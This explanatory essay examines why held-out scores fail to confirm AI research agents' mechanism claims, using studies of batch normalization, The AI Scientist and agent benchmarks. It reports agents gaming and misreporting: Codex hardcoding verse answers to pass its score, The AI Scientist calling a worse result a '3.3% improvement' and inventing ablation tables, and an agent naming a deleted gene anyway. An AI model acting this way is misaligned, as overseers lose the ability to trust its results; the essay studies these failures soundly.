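# Why held-out scores cannot confirm an agent's claimed mechanism

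## What a held-out score shows and what a mechanism claim adds

A research agent is an AI system that proposes methods, runs experiments and writes up the results with little human help. Many of these agents work on machine learning, where the cycle is short. The agent edits a training program, runs it, checks the score, keeps or drops the change, and starts again, sometimes hundreds of times. It produces a piece of code and a text about it. The text normally claims that the method works and that it works because of some feature X, such as better treatment of rare examples or steadier training. Readers tend to treat these two claims as one.

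A mechanism claim states what causes a method to work, for example that feature X produces the gain. If the claim is true, an engineer can remove everything except X, guess which changes of data or scale will break the method, and try X on other problems. If X is the wrong feature, this guidance is wrong too, even though the code runs as well as before. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore wants evaluators to measure an AI scientist's task outcome and the fidelity of its mechanism separately. Someone who only wants to run the code on more data of the same kind can often do without the explanation.

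The usual way to check whether a method works is to test it on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in developing it. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of this check for an agent that enters Kaggle competitions, which are public contests in predictive modelling. The agent trained on 80% of the labelled examples. Another 10%, with the answers hidden, supplied the scores that steered the search, and the final 10% was used only to pick the winning program. The agent never saw the contest's own test set, so the result on that set is a held-out score. A fresh task is a harder test because the method must work on a problem that the agent did not see during development. An out-of-distribution test is a held-out test whose data come from a different source than the development data, or are of a different kind, such as when a classifier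 developed on one hospital's scans is scored on another's.

### What held-out tests catch

When an agent tries two hundred variants and reports the best score, that score reflects luck as well as merit. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent that scored 0.52 on a 50-sample evaluation, took the score for a real improvement, and spent six more rounds of training trying to match or beat it. If the score is a plain proportion of right answers, its standard error is about 0.07. The agent had already seen swings of 0.06 between nearly identical strategies, so the apparent improvement was probably noise.

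Hambardzumyan and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. When their agent chose its own validation examples and reported its own scores, it reached about the 57th percentile of the contest rankings after one day and was no higher after three. With a fixed, hidden evaluation, its percentile rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the stagnation to lucky splits and faulty evaluation code. Earlier researchers had blamed this kind of stagnation on overfitting, meaning that the agent fitted its programs to quirks of the validation data, but in this study, choosing the final program with the examples that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with unseen ones.

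*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) documents a cruder failure, memorised answers. The task came from a real application that checks people's recitation of the Quran from memory. A program receives a noisy speech-recognition transcript and must name the verses recited and divide the transcript among them, or decline if the recording is not a recitation. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each started three times from an empty program, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. The score adds up errors, so lower is better, and the empty program scores 2.0.

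In the first study, the agents optimised on the same 258 recordings used to score them. Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. All six runs arrived at the same general algorithm, and the two agents stayed fairly close for the first dozen or so experiments. Codex then kept improving, largely by writing answers into its code. Its three final programs contained 39, 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One of the Codex programs mapped a single garbled transcript directly to its verse.

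For the second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings and let the agents optimise on the other 151. They told both agents about the split, stopped printing the correct answers in failure reports, and kept each run from accessing the others' files. The hardcoded verse numbers disappeared. Codex's two best runs still had an error of about 0.008 on the visible recordings and about ten times that on the held-out ones, a gap that nobody could have learned about from the visible score. The researchers had expected Codex's solution to transfer badly, but on the held-out recordings it did better than Claude Code's at verse detection and splitting, with an error of 0.085 against 0.121. Its average on the full score was worse, but only because one run accepted a recording that was not a recitation. The test set had just two such recordings, so that one mistake carried a penalty of 0.5.

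Askarbekuly and colleagues write in their conclusion that the agents' memorising vanished "with one paragraph of disclosure". But they had changed four things at once, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, and they add that disclosure alone should account for less of the effect than all four changes together. Another of the changes, withholding the correct answers, left the agents with little to memorise. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the new set-up works, but hardly any evidence that it works because of the disclosure. Repeating it with only the disclosure varied would help test that explanation, and the researchers name this as the most valuable follow-up.

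There is an old worry that validation data wear out. An agent that reads its validation score hundreds of times could slowly fit its choices to the accidents of one sample, and yet in practice this happens less than theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested an explanation: successful strategies are short. If a strategy fits into a brief message, the message has little room for accidents of the sample. The mathematics is standard. Suppose the final model depends on the validation set only through one of M possible messages, all fixed in advance, and the set has n examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the validation error of every such model lies within

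√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

of its true error. Each possible message is another chance to be lucky, but the number of chances enters only through its logarithm. In one of their set-ups the agent submits at most 50 models and hears only "improved" or "not improved" each time. By the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible histories. With 5,000 validation examples, and a 5% risk of error shared among seven improvements, the guaranteed margin is 4.7 percentage points, against 2.4 for the first improvement. Fourteen million histories merely double it.

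The experiments covered eight datasets, including census tables, images and text. One agent, the explorer, searched for good models using validation scores. Another compressed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then received the prompt and the training data, but no validation data or explorer code. At 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had improved its record, the fresh agent came within 5% of the explorer's performance or beat it. With a blank prompt, a fresh agent reached only the level of the explorer's first attempt. Limiting the explorer's feedback to one bit per model did not worsen its results on any dataset.

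Bertran and colleagues also tried to disprove their account. They gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. The validation result beat the held-out result by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. At all 38, a fresh agent working from a 128-token prompt failed to reproduce the explorer's validation score. It also failed at 6 of the other 64.

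That is good evidence that ordinary agent search yields methods that work. It also shows how little an explanation contributes to the score. The short prompts are recipes. One lists an image classifier's layers, dropout rate, learning rate and batch size, and gives no reason for any of them. The fresh agent got the gain without whatever explanation the explorer had written in its logs. Compressing the prompt also doesn't show which ingredient matters. In one language-modelling run, performance held down to 16 tokens and collapsed at 8, when the prompt lost the batch size, a layer-width ratio and a normalisation step all at once.

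### Two explanations and one score

Suppose an agent reports a gain and credits feature X, while a critic suspects that the new code simply trains for longer. The critic has a rival explanation: another account of the same gain that also fits the scores seen so far. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new result on the odds between them:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | claimed mechanism) / P(result | rival)

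The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which determines how far the odds move. Suppose the new result is a gain on held-out data, which has probability 0.9 if X is the cause. It has the same probability if longer training is the cause, because longer training helps on new data too. The ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds don't change. Now suppose someone removes X, keeps the training time the same, and the gain vanishes. That result might have probability 0.9 if X is the cause and 0.1 if training time is. The odds in favor of X rise ninefold, so a reader who began at even odds now gives X a probability of 90%. If the gain had survived, the odds would have moved ninefold the other way (0.1/0.9).

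A held-out success feels like support for X because it makes a third possibility, that the gain was a fluke, less likely. Suppose that before the test the probability of a fluke is 50%, of X 25% and of longer training 25%. Suppose also that a fluke would produce a held-out gain one time in ten, and that X or longer training would each produce one nine times in ten. After a successful test, the probability of a fluke falls to 10%, while X and longer training rise to 45% each. Confidence in X has nearly doubled, but X is still no more likely than longer training. More successes on tests of the same kind would push both towards 50% without favouring either, because success is equally likely under both explanations.

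Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove a strict version of the point for agents that analyse data. For any run on a given dataset, there could be two agents that produce exactly that run but would behave differently if the evidence in the data changed. A grader who sees only the original run must give both the same mark. On 18 questions about single-cell biology, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without any data, so analysing the data and remembering the answer would produce much the same benchmark score. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that was the right answer. The agent noted that the gene was missing, named it anyway, and got full marks. When Zhang and Li withdrew or reversed the evidence, only 41% of answers were both correct and responsive to the data.

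*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also measures prediction and understanding separately. Agents investigate 26 open problems from six sciences and submit a mechanism as both an explanation and a program. The program has to predict held-out measurements, and AI judges check which of 306 scientific insights the mechanism supports. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra nearly equalled the human solutions in predictive accuracy (47.4% against 48.8%) but supported far fewer of the insights (29.4% against 69.7%). The comparison with humans is a little unfair, because some of the insight questions come from the human scientists' own findings. The comparison between agents avoids that problem and may be more informative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the same predictive accuracy as GPT 6 Astra, 47.4%, but supported 42.4% of the insights.

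Held-out scores can still be evidence about mechanism, but only to the extent that rival explanations predict different scores. Memorisation is one such rival, since it predicts that the gain will vanish on new data. The figures of Bertran and colleagues allow a rough likelihood ratio. Their fresh agents had never seen the validation examples, so their scores on those examples were held-out scores. These agents failed to reproduce the explorer's result at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the 64 sound ones. A failure therefore favours overfitting by a ratio of between ten and eleven, which is as strong as the ablation imagined above.

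A held-out score cannot distinguish the claimed mechanism from other explanations that predict the same gain. The gain could come from an ordinary side effect, such as the longer training, or from a shortcut, which is a pattern in the data that yields right answers without the ability or process being studied. The same pattern can also hold in the held-out data. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) notes this of agents that learned to pick the most frequent answer in mathematics. An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if the new source lacks the pattern.

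A held-out gain can also favor X slightly. If the gain has probability 0.9 under X and 0.8 under the rival, one success raises the odds of X over the rival by an eighth, and ten independent successes would more than triple them. But successes on ten similar datasets are rarely independent in the way this calculation requires, because a rival that can explain the first will usually explain the rest for the same reason.

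### The no-miracles objection

Philosophers of science have a serious objection to this line of thought, which is that an explanation cannot be badly wrong if the method it describes keeps succeeding on new data. The objection comes from the miracle argument for scientific realism, which holds that theories far from the truth could not predict as well as ours do except by a miracle. *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, by Musgrave, describes realism as the view that science seeks the truth and sometimes finds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* traces the argument's name to Hilary Putnam's claim that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a ...".

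One well-known answer, due to Bas van Fraassen, is that scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the surviving ones succeed. *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* defends that answer. Realists respond, as Lyons reports in *Scientific Realism*, that selection may explain why we have successful theories but not why a particular theory goes on to predict something new. The realists' response is right about research agents. Picking the best of two hundred runs explains a high validation score but not a gain on a fresh task, so when that gain appears, something about the method must be good.

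That something is in the code, though. A physicist derives a prediction from a theory, so the measurement tests the theory. Nobody derives a benchmark score from the paragraph that explains a method. The computer runs the code and returns the same number whether the explanation given is X, longer training, or nothing at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the realist Philip Kitcher's division of theories into "working posits", which produce the success and deserve belief, and "idle parts", which do not. The explanation is an idle part with respect to the held-out score until somebody derives a prediction from it.

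The objector could reply that the agent may have found the method by reasoning from X, in which case X contributed to the result after all. This deserves some weight. How much depends on the likelihood ratio, and therefore on how often an agent with a wrong idea would still have ended up with working code. An agent that tries many variants and keeps whatever scores well would probably do so often, which keeps the ratio near one. Even in physics, where the theory does produce the prediction, a false theory can predict remarkably well. Lyons gives the example of Kepler, who held that the planets are naturally at rest and that an emanation from the Sun pushes them along. From this he correctly predicted that the Sun spins in the direction in which the planets move.

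Another criticism of the no-miracles argument is that it neglects base rates. Suppose a medical test never misses a disease but gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people. If one person in a hundred is ill, only about 9% of those who test positive have the disease. Inferring a theory's truth from its success likewise requires knowing how common true theories are. Devitt (2019), in *The “No-Miracles Argument” Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, answers that realists defend only a restricted group of theories, while Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, finds an earlier defence by Stathis Psillos inadequate. The dispute matters less for held-out scores, because a false explanation attached to working code passes a held-out test as often as a true one. The test's false-alarm rate for explanations is close to 100%, so even someone who knew how often agents' explanations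 are true would learn little from a success.

A result can change the odds between competing explanations if they do not all predict it, and three kinds of test are meant to produce such results. A targeted ablation removes or replaces only the feature credited with the gain and measures how much of the gain is left. A pre-registered prediction is an outcome that follows from the mechanism claim and that investigators record before running the experiment. Investigators choose a discriminating test because rival explanations predict different results on it.

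## Batch normalization: testing the explanation of a method that worked

Batch normalization makes neural networks train faster. Its inventors published it in 2015 with an explanation of why it works. The technique was in use across deep learning by the time other researchers tested that explanation directly in 2018. Research agents now raise the same problem these human researchers faced, which is that a method's success is little evidence of why it works.

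### The method and its explanation, 2015–2017

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum to the next layer. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, the program computes the loss (a measure of the network's error) on a mini-batch, often a few dozen examples, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, or step size, sets how far the weights move.

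Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, inserted an extra operation between the layers. Suppose that a unit produces the values x₁ to xₘ for the m examples in a mini-batch. The operation computes their mean and variance, standardises each value, and then rescales it:

μ = (x₁ + … + xₘ) / m

σ² = ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (xₘ − μ)²) / m

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can restore the original scale if that helps. After training, fixed averages replace the mini-batch's mean and variance.

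Four examples with the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so their standardised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in the earlier layers turns the values into 12, 14, 16 and 18, the standardised values stay the same.

Ioffe and Szegedy thought that batch normalization speeds up training by holding steady the mean and variance of a network's activations (the values its units produce). Every training step changes the early layers, which changes the inputs to the later layers, so the later layers must keep adapting to new inputs while they learn. The two researchers called this problem "internal covariate shift", which they defined as the change in the distribution of a network's activations that results from changes in its weights.

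They had little evidence for the drift itself. They trained one small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with and without batch normalization, and plotted how the inputs to one typical unit changed during training. With batch normalization, the inputs were much steadier, and the network learned faster and scored higher on held-out digits. The plot could not show that the steadier inputs caused the faster learning or the higher score.

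The evidence for the method was far better. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, Google's Inception network needed 31 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Adding batch normalization alone reduced this to 13.3 million. A version with five times the learning rate and six other changes needed only 2.1 million, which gave the paper its headline figure of 14 times fewer steps. Six normalised networks together missed the correct class in their top five guesses on 4.82% of 100,000 test images, beating the best published result.

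Those are real held-out successes, but Ioffe and Szegedy also list other effects of normalization that could have produced them. It allows higher learning rates, stops large weights from inflating the training signal, and adds a little randomness, because each example's output depends on the others in its mini-batch. They came closer to testing their explanation when they trained Inception with sigmoid units, whose outputs barely change when their inputs are far from zero. The normalized version reached 69.8% accuracy, while the ordinary one never did better than chance. They credited the reduction in drift. But normalization also keeps the inputs in the range where sigmoids respond, which would help even if the inputs would not otherwise have drifted.

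Later papers adopted the explanation along with the method. *Recurrent Batch Normalization* (2016) extended the technique to recurrent networks, which process sequences, and repeated the 2015 explanation. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) attributed the "significant performance jump" to the reduction of internal covariate shift and proposed a new way to reduce it. By 2018 the original paper had more than 6,000 citations. In a 2017 award talk, the machine-learning researcher Ali Rahimi compared the field to alchemy. According to a summary on ShortScience, Rahimi used batch normalization as a central example of a technique with a poorly supported explanation.

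### Putting the drift back, 2018

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation by restoring the drift while keeping the normalization. They trained VGG, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 15,000 steps per run with mini-batches of 128 images. Test accuracy was 83% with normalization and 80% without it.

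They then trained a third network with random noise added after each normalization layer. At every step, they drew a new shift and stretch for each unit. The shift moved the unit's mean by up to about 0.5 in either direction, and the stretch multiplied its spread by roughly 1 to 1.25, with some further variation between examples. The next layer therefore received inputs from a different distribution at every step.

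This network trained almost as well as the normalised network and much better than the plain one, although its inputs were less steady than the plain network's. If steadier inputs produced the gain from normalisation, this network should have lost much of it. The noise was strong enough to matter, because the plain network failed to train at all when Santurkar and colleagues added the same noise to it.

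The design tests the mechanism because it changes the supposed cause and leaves the method in place. Removing the layers would have been much less informative, because that also removes the steadying effect, the higher learning rates and everything else the layers provide, so every explanation predicts that the gain will disappear. If the layers stay and the drift is restored, the 2015 explanation predicts worse performance, but rival explanations need not predict this.

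Unlike natural drift, the noise is drawn afresh at each step and has no trend, so a layer might settle on weights that work well on average. That would be harder if its inputs moved steadily in one direction. The collapse of the plain network is also consistent with a weaker explanation, that normalization makes a network tolerate drift without reducing it. Two other results in the paper help address these objections.

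Santurkar and colleagues also tried normalizing by other measures of size, which does not guarantee a steady mean and variance. Even without added noise, the layer inputs in these networks drifted more during training than those in unnormalized networks, but the networks still trained about as well as with batch normalization.

They also measured the drift directly. Plots showed that the inputs to VGG's layers were about as steady in the plain networks as in the normalized ones. They then defined drift more broadly, as the change in a layer's gradient when the earlier layers update. A layer's gradient is the list of numbers that gives the direction and rate at which its weights should change. If G is the gradient before the update and G′ is the gradient on the same examples afterwards, the drift is ‖G − G′‖, the size of the difference. If normalization reduced this drift, or made the layers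 less sensitive to it, the difference should be smaller in the normalized networks.

In VGG, the normalised networks had about as much of this drift as the plain ones, or more. The difference was clearer in a 25-layer linear network, a simplified model without the non-linear step between layers, trained on artificial data. The plain version had almost no drift. In the normalised version, G and G′ were nearly uncorrelated, yet it trained far better.

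Together these results are strong evidence against Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation. They come mainly from one image network and one dataset, though Santurkar and colleagues report similar preliminary results on other architectures. The noise experiment concerns training performance, so it is less relevant to why normalised networks do better on new images.

### The smoother loss surface and its critics

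Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. This surface is like a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Training moves downhill using the gradient, which gives the slope only at the current position. On a rough surface, the slope can change completely within one step, so steps must be short. Longer steps are safe on a smooth surface because the slope changes slowly.

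They supported it with measurements and theorems. At points during VGG's training they moved along the gradient and recorded how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed by close to a hundred times less in the normalised network. Their first theorem compares two networks that are identical except for one normalization layer. If g is the gradient of the plain network's loss with respect to a unit's m outputs, and ĝ is the normalised network's, then

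‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · ( ‖g‖² − (1/m)(sum of g)² − (1/m)(g · x̂)² )

The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would shift all the outputs together or stretch them, and normalization cancels both changes. The loss is therefore less steep, provided γ is not much larger than σ.

Santurkar and colleagues tested the smoothness explanation less severely than the one it replaced. Networks with batch normalization had smoother loss surfaces and trained faster, and so did networks with other kinds of normalization. But they did not keep the normalization layers and roughen the surface to see whether the speedup disappeared. Their evidence that smoothness caused the faster training was mostly that the two occurred together.

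Within weeks, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) offered a rival explanation in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, arguing that most of the benefit comes from the higher learning rates that the layers permit. They could train a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1 with normalization, but had to lower the rate to 0.0001 without it. When they trained the normalized network at 0.0001, it did no better than the plain one. This experiment also kept the method and removed a supposed cause, and here the gain vanished.

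Bjorck and colleagues found that in a deep network without batch normalization, a large step makes the activations grow from layer to layer until the loss explodes. In their explanation, normalization permits higher learning rates because it resets the activations' size at every layer. They therefore predicted that updating the mean and variance only every other mini-batch would remove this protection. It did, although the same result might have been predicted from an explanation based on drift. A single normalization layer at the end of the network captured about two-thirds of the improvement.

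But higher learning rates can't be the whole explanation, because VGG did better with normalization even when both versions used a rate of 0.1. The results may differ because the other network had 110 layers and was trained at a tiny learning rate.

*PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) found evidence against the smoothness account by measuring the curvature of the loss surface from its second derivatives. Removing normalization made the surface rougher in networks of 32 and 38 layers, as the account predicts, but smoother in a 20-layer network. The paper also pointed out that the 2018 theorems cover one layer at a time and do not carry over to a whole network.

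Cohen and colleagues (2021) made a more damaging criticism in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. In a simple valley with curvature λ, the slope at distance d from the bottom is λd, so a step with learning rate η leads to the position d(1 − ηλ). If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and training becomes unstable. Cohen and colleagues found that when a network trains on all its data at once, the curvature tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. This happened with and without batch normalization. The normalized network still trained faster at every learning rate they tried, but its path was not smoother.

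Cohen and colleagues then re-examined the 2018 plots. One showed the smoothness of VGG's surface along the training path at a learning rate of 0.1. The values for both networks hovered around 20, which is 2/0.1, although they varied less for the normalized one. Another plot, for the linear network, showed a large advantage for normalization, but Santurkar and colleagues had measured smoothness over distances up to 30 times the training step. When Cohen and colleagues repeated the measurement at the actual step size, the advantage disappeared. They allowed that greater smoothness at long distances might explain why normalized networks tolerate larger steps. The smoothness account would then explain less, and would be closer to Bjorck and colleagues' explanation.

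### Where the question stands

The 2015 explanation has lost most of its standing among people who study the question, but it persists elsewhere. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that it "seems not to be a valid explanation". The tutorial *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (March 2026) still presents internal covariate shift as the problem that normalization reduces. The method's reputation hardly suffered, and in July 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time award. *BatchNorm ten years on* (kyscg, 2025) reports that part of Ioffe's accompanying talk, *Batch Normalization: the right, the wrong, and the unexpected* (2025), covered later research into why the method works.

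No replacement has won general agreement. Peng, Yu and Yu (2024), in *Re-Thinking the Effectiveness of Batch Normalization and Beyond*, question whether smoothness is enough to explain the benefits. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) defends a version of the smoothness explanation by proving that normalization layers can reduce a bound on the network's steepness exponentially as their number grows. That bound concerns the worst case, while Cohen and colleagues took their measurements along the path that training takes. Their result also needs adjusting for ordinary training, which uses mini-batches. In that setting, the curvature stays below 2/η, and a related quantity computed on the mini-batches settles at 2/η instead. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports this finding from earlier work and offers an explanation of the difference.

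Another line of research removes the normalization layers and tries to get their benefits in other ways. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes two early successes, Fixup and SkipInit, which scale a network's weights or branches at the start of training. *Training Deep Normalization-Free Spiking Neural Networks with Lateral Inhibition* (2025) does something similar for networks whose units communicate in pulses, and reaches 92% on CIFAR-10. Replacing its special starting weights with standard ones made training fail or greatly reduced accuracy. *Geometry, Not Statistics* (2026) proposes a design without normalization for both image networks and transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

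These networks show that good training does not require normalization layers. Several of them work by controlling the size of the signals, which fits the explanation of Bjorck and colleagues fairly well, but a substitute may match the original's score for a different reason. *NoMorelization* (2022) gives an example from NFNets, a leading family of networks without normalization. With extra regularization (measures against overfitting), such a network could beat an ordinary one with batch normalization. The same measures improved the network with batch normalization even more, so they had added a new benefit without replacing the one the layers provide.

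## The AI Scientist and InnovationEval: checking a credited component by ablation

The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI with researchers in Oxford and Vancouver, is a research agent that produces complete machine-learning papers for less than $15 each. Its developers, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), introduced it in *The AI Scientist*, where they examined one of its papers, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", in detail. They thought the method worked but doubted the agent's explanation of why, and they could point to the lines of code that caused their doubt. They raised this doubt in the same paper that introduced the agent, whereas batch normalization was three years old before anyone directly tested its explanation.

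### A denoiser with two branches

The agent's paper is about diffusion models, which many image generators use. During training, a program adds random noise to real examples in many small steps (100 here), and a network learns to predict the noise from the noisy example and the step number. To generate a new example, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it a little at a time. The AI Scientist had only toy data, four sets of 100,000 points in the plane that trace a circle, a line, two crescent moons and a dinosaur.

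The baseline was one small network that received the two coordinates of a noisy point. The agent replaced it with two networks of the same size, which it named the global branch and the local branch. The global branch received the point itself. The local branch was supposed to receive an "upscaled" version, consisting of four numbers that a trainable linear layer computes from the two coordinates. A smaller network took the step number t and produced two weights that add up to 1. For a noisy point x, the prediction was

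w₁(t) · Global(x, t) + w₂(t) · Local(Wx + b, t)

where W and b are the numbers that the linear layer learns.

In the agent's explanation, one branch captures the overall shape, the other captures fine detail, and the weights shift the balance between them as the noise is removed. The agent measured success by KL divergence, a measure of how far the generated points' distribution is from the real one. Lower is better, and zero means that the two are identical. These are the scores in its paper:

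| Network | Circle | Dinosaur | Line | Moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network (baseline) | 0.354 | 0.989 | 0.161 | 0.090 |
| Two branches, equal fixed weights | 0.369 | 0.820 | 0.172 | 0.100 |
| Two branches, learned weights | 0.347 | 0.871 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
| Two branches, run for analysing the weights | 0.361 | 1.034 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
| Two branches, larger weight network (final) | 0.345 | 0.862 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

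The headline result was a 12.8% reduction on the dinosaur dataset, from 0.989 to 0.862. Results improved by 2.5% on the circle dataset and 5.0% on the line dataset. They got slightly worse on the moons dataset, which the agent reported as a "3.3% improvement".

The agent called these runs an ablation study and concluded that the learned weights were important. Learned weights beat fixed weights on the circle, line and moons datasets. But on the dinosaur dataset, the source of the headline result, fixed weights did better than the final design, with a reduction of 17%. None of the runs changed the local branch's input, so none tested the idea of two scales.

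The differences may also be mostly noise. The agent described the fourth run as a study of how the weights behave and mentioned no change to the network, but the dinosaur score went from 0.871 in the third run to 1.034 in the fourth. If the two networks were the same, chance alone moved the score by 0.163, more than the headline gain of 0.127. The paper reports one run per design on each dataset.

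The agent hardly tested generalization. It trained a separate model for each of the four shapes, described no split between training and test data, and revised the design after seeing its scores on the same shapes. These are therefore development scores, and the paper does not show how the method would do on a fifth shape or on data with more than two dimensions. Lu and colleagues point out that they restricted the system to these datasets, so the narrow range is not the agent's fault.

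### Two scales, two experts or more parameters

Lu and colleagues found an error in the code. The linear layer turns two coordinates into four numbers, but the program passes only the first two to the local branch. Both branches therefore receive two numbers, and the upscaling amounts to an ordinary linear layer that can shift, rotate, stretch or skew the plane.

This does not quite refute the agent's explanation. A layer that stretches the plane magnifies small differences in position, which could in principle help the local branch pick up finer detail. But the layer can shrink the plane just as easily, and nothing else in the design reserves fine detail for that branch. Anyone with the trained network could check whether the layer magnifies at all by looking at the four numbers in W that the program uses.

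Lu and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the network resembles a mixture of experts. This design is common in large language models. Several subnetworks work on the same problem, and a small gating network sets how much each contributes. Here the two branches would be the experts and the weight network the gate. The gain would come from the two branches specialising in different stages of noise removal, whatever their inputs. Lu and colleagues accept that such a network might end up with one global and one local expert, as the agent claimed, but say that this needs more rigorous investigation.

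The agent plotted the weights, and they do change during denoising. On the circle dataset, by its account, the global branch dominates early and the local branch later. Lu and colleagues take the changing weights as a sign that "something non-trivial is happening", which is fair, but the plot doesn't favour either explanation, because a gate that chooses between two experts would also change its weights from step to step. The agent chose the names "global" and "local" before training, so the curves would carry those labels whatever the branches had learned.

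Two networks have about twice as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as one and took about twice as long to train (75 seconds instead of 37), which could also explain the result. Lu and colleagues say that The AI Scientist's small experiment budget made it hard to control for parameters, computation or running time, and that this often led to deceptive or inaccurate conclusions. They suspect that extra parameters explain the gain in another of its papers, "StyleFusion", where the agent added a "style adapter" to a small language model and credited the gain to the model's handling of writing styles. The labels meant to teach the model about style appear to have been assigned at random at every update, in which case the model can't have learned style from them.

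In its announcement, Sakana AI calls the denoising paper's explanation a "slightly unconvincing interpretation of why its method is successful". This understates the problem, because the code did not do what the explanation required. The system's automated reviewer rejected the paper and flagged insufficient ablation studies, but only partly identified the problem with the upscaling layer. The explanation affects what to try next. Someone who believes in the two scales would work on better upscaling, while Lu and colleagues say that a supervisor might tell the agent to study mixtures of experts instead.

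### An ablation for the denoiser

A targeted ablation could separate these explanations. The following design is an illustration, and Lu and colleagues report no such experiment.

The ablation would keep both branches and the weight network but give both branches the original point. This would remove the linear layer's 12 parameters from a network with hundreds of thousands, leaving its size effectively unchanged. The gain should shrink if it depends on two scales and remain if it comes from having two experts.

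That variant can't show whether the gain comes from having two experts or from the network's size, because the gain would remain under either explanation. Testing a single network with as many parameters as the two branches combined would separate them. The number of connections between two layers grows with the square of their width, so this network's layers need to be only about one and a half times as wide as those in each branch.

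| Variant | If two scales cause the gain | If two experts cause it | If extra parameters cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches, same input | Gain shrinks | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| One wider network | Gain shrinks | Gain shrinks | Gain remains |

If the first variant kept half of the gain, the different inputs would probably account for part of the gain and the two-branch structure or the size for the rest.

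Repairing the error so that all four numbers reach the local branch would also be worthwhile. If the repaired network did better, that would suggest that using two scales is a good idea, but the score in the agent's paper would still come from a network that lacked the intended upscaling.

The design needs repeated runs. The two dinosaur scores that may come from the same network, 0.871 and 1.034, imply a standard deviation of about 0.115. Two runs give only a crude estimate, but it is enough for planning. When each network is trained n times, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

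0.115 × √(2/n)

With 17 runs of each, the standard error of the gain would be about 0.04, and a true gain of 0.127 would be three times that. At the reported training times, 17 runs each of the baseline, the agent's network and the two variants would take about an hour and a quarter. The experiment was easily feasible, at least for the one dataset where the gain looked substantial.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of The AI Scientist with a separate ablation stage at the end of its experiments. This improves on the 2024 version, which sometimes invented a table of ablations when a prompt demanded them. But an ablation stage only helps if the agent removes the right component. In the denoising paper, the agent varied the weights, which it regarded as its main innovation, without questioning the upscaling. Yamada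 and colleagues still list incorrect implementations of the main idea among the common failures.

### InnovationEval

The AI Scientist's denoising paper used an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, and very little computing power. Neither limitation applied to InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the test, which measures whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers recently published and that the agent has never seen.

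In the first round, the human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It belongs to post-training, the further training that a language model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and no internet access. Each had to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Owen and Bye express the results as a share of the human gain:

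share = (agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline)

Assessed generously, Sol's method achieved 35%. But it made training much slower, so longer training could again explain the result. Owen and Bye therefore compared scores at similar elapsed times. They also excluded the part of Sol's improvement that came from repeating runs and keeping good results, which they considered outside the task. With both corrections, the share fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

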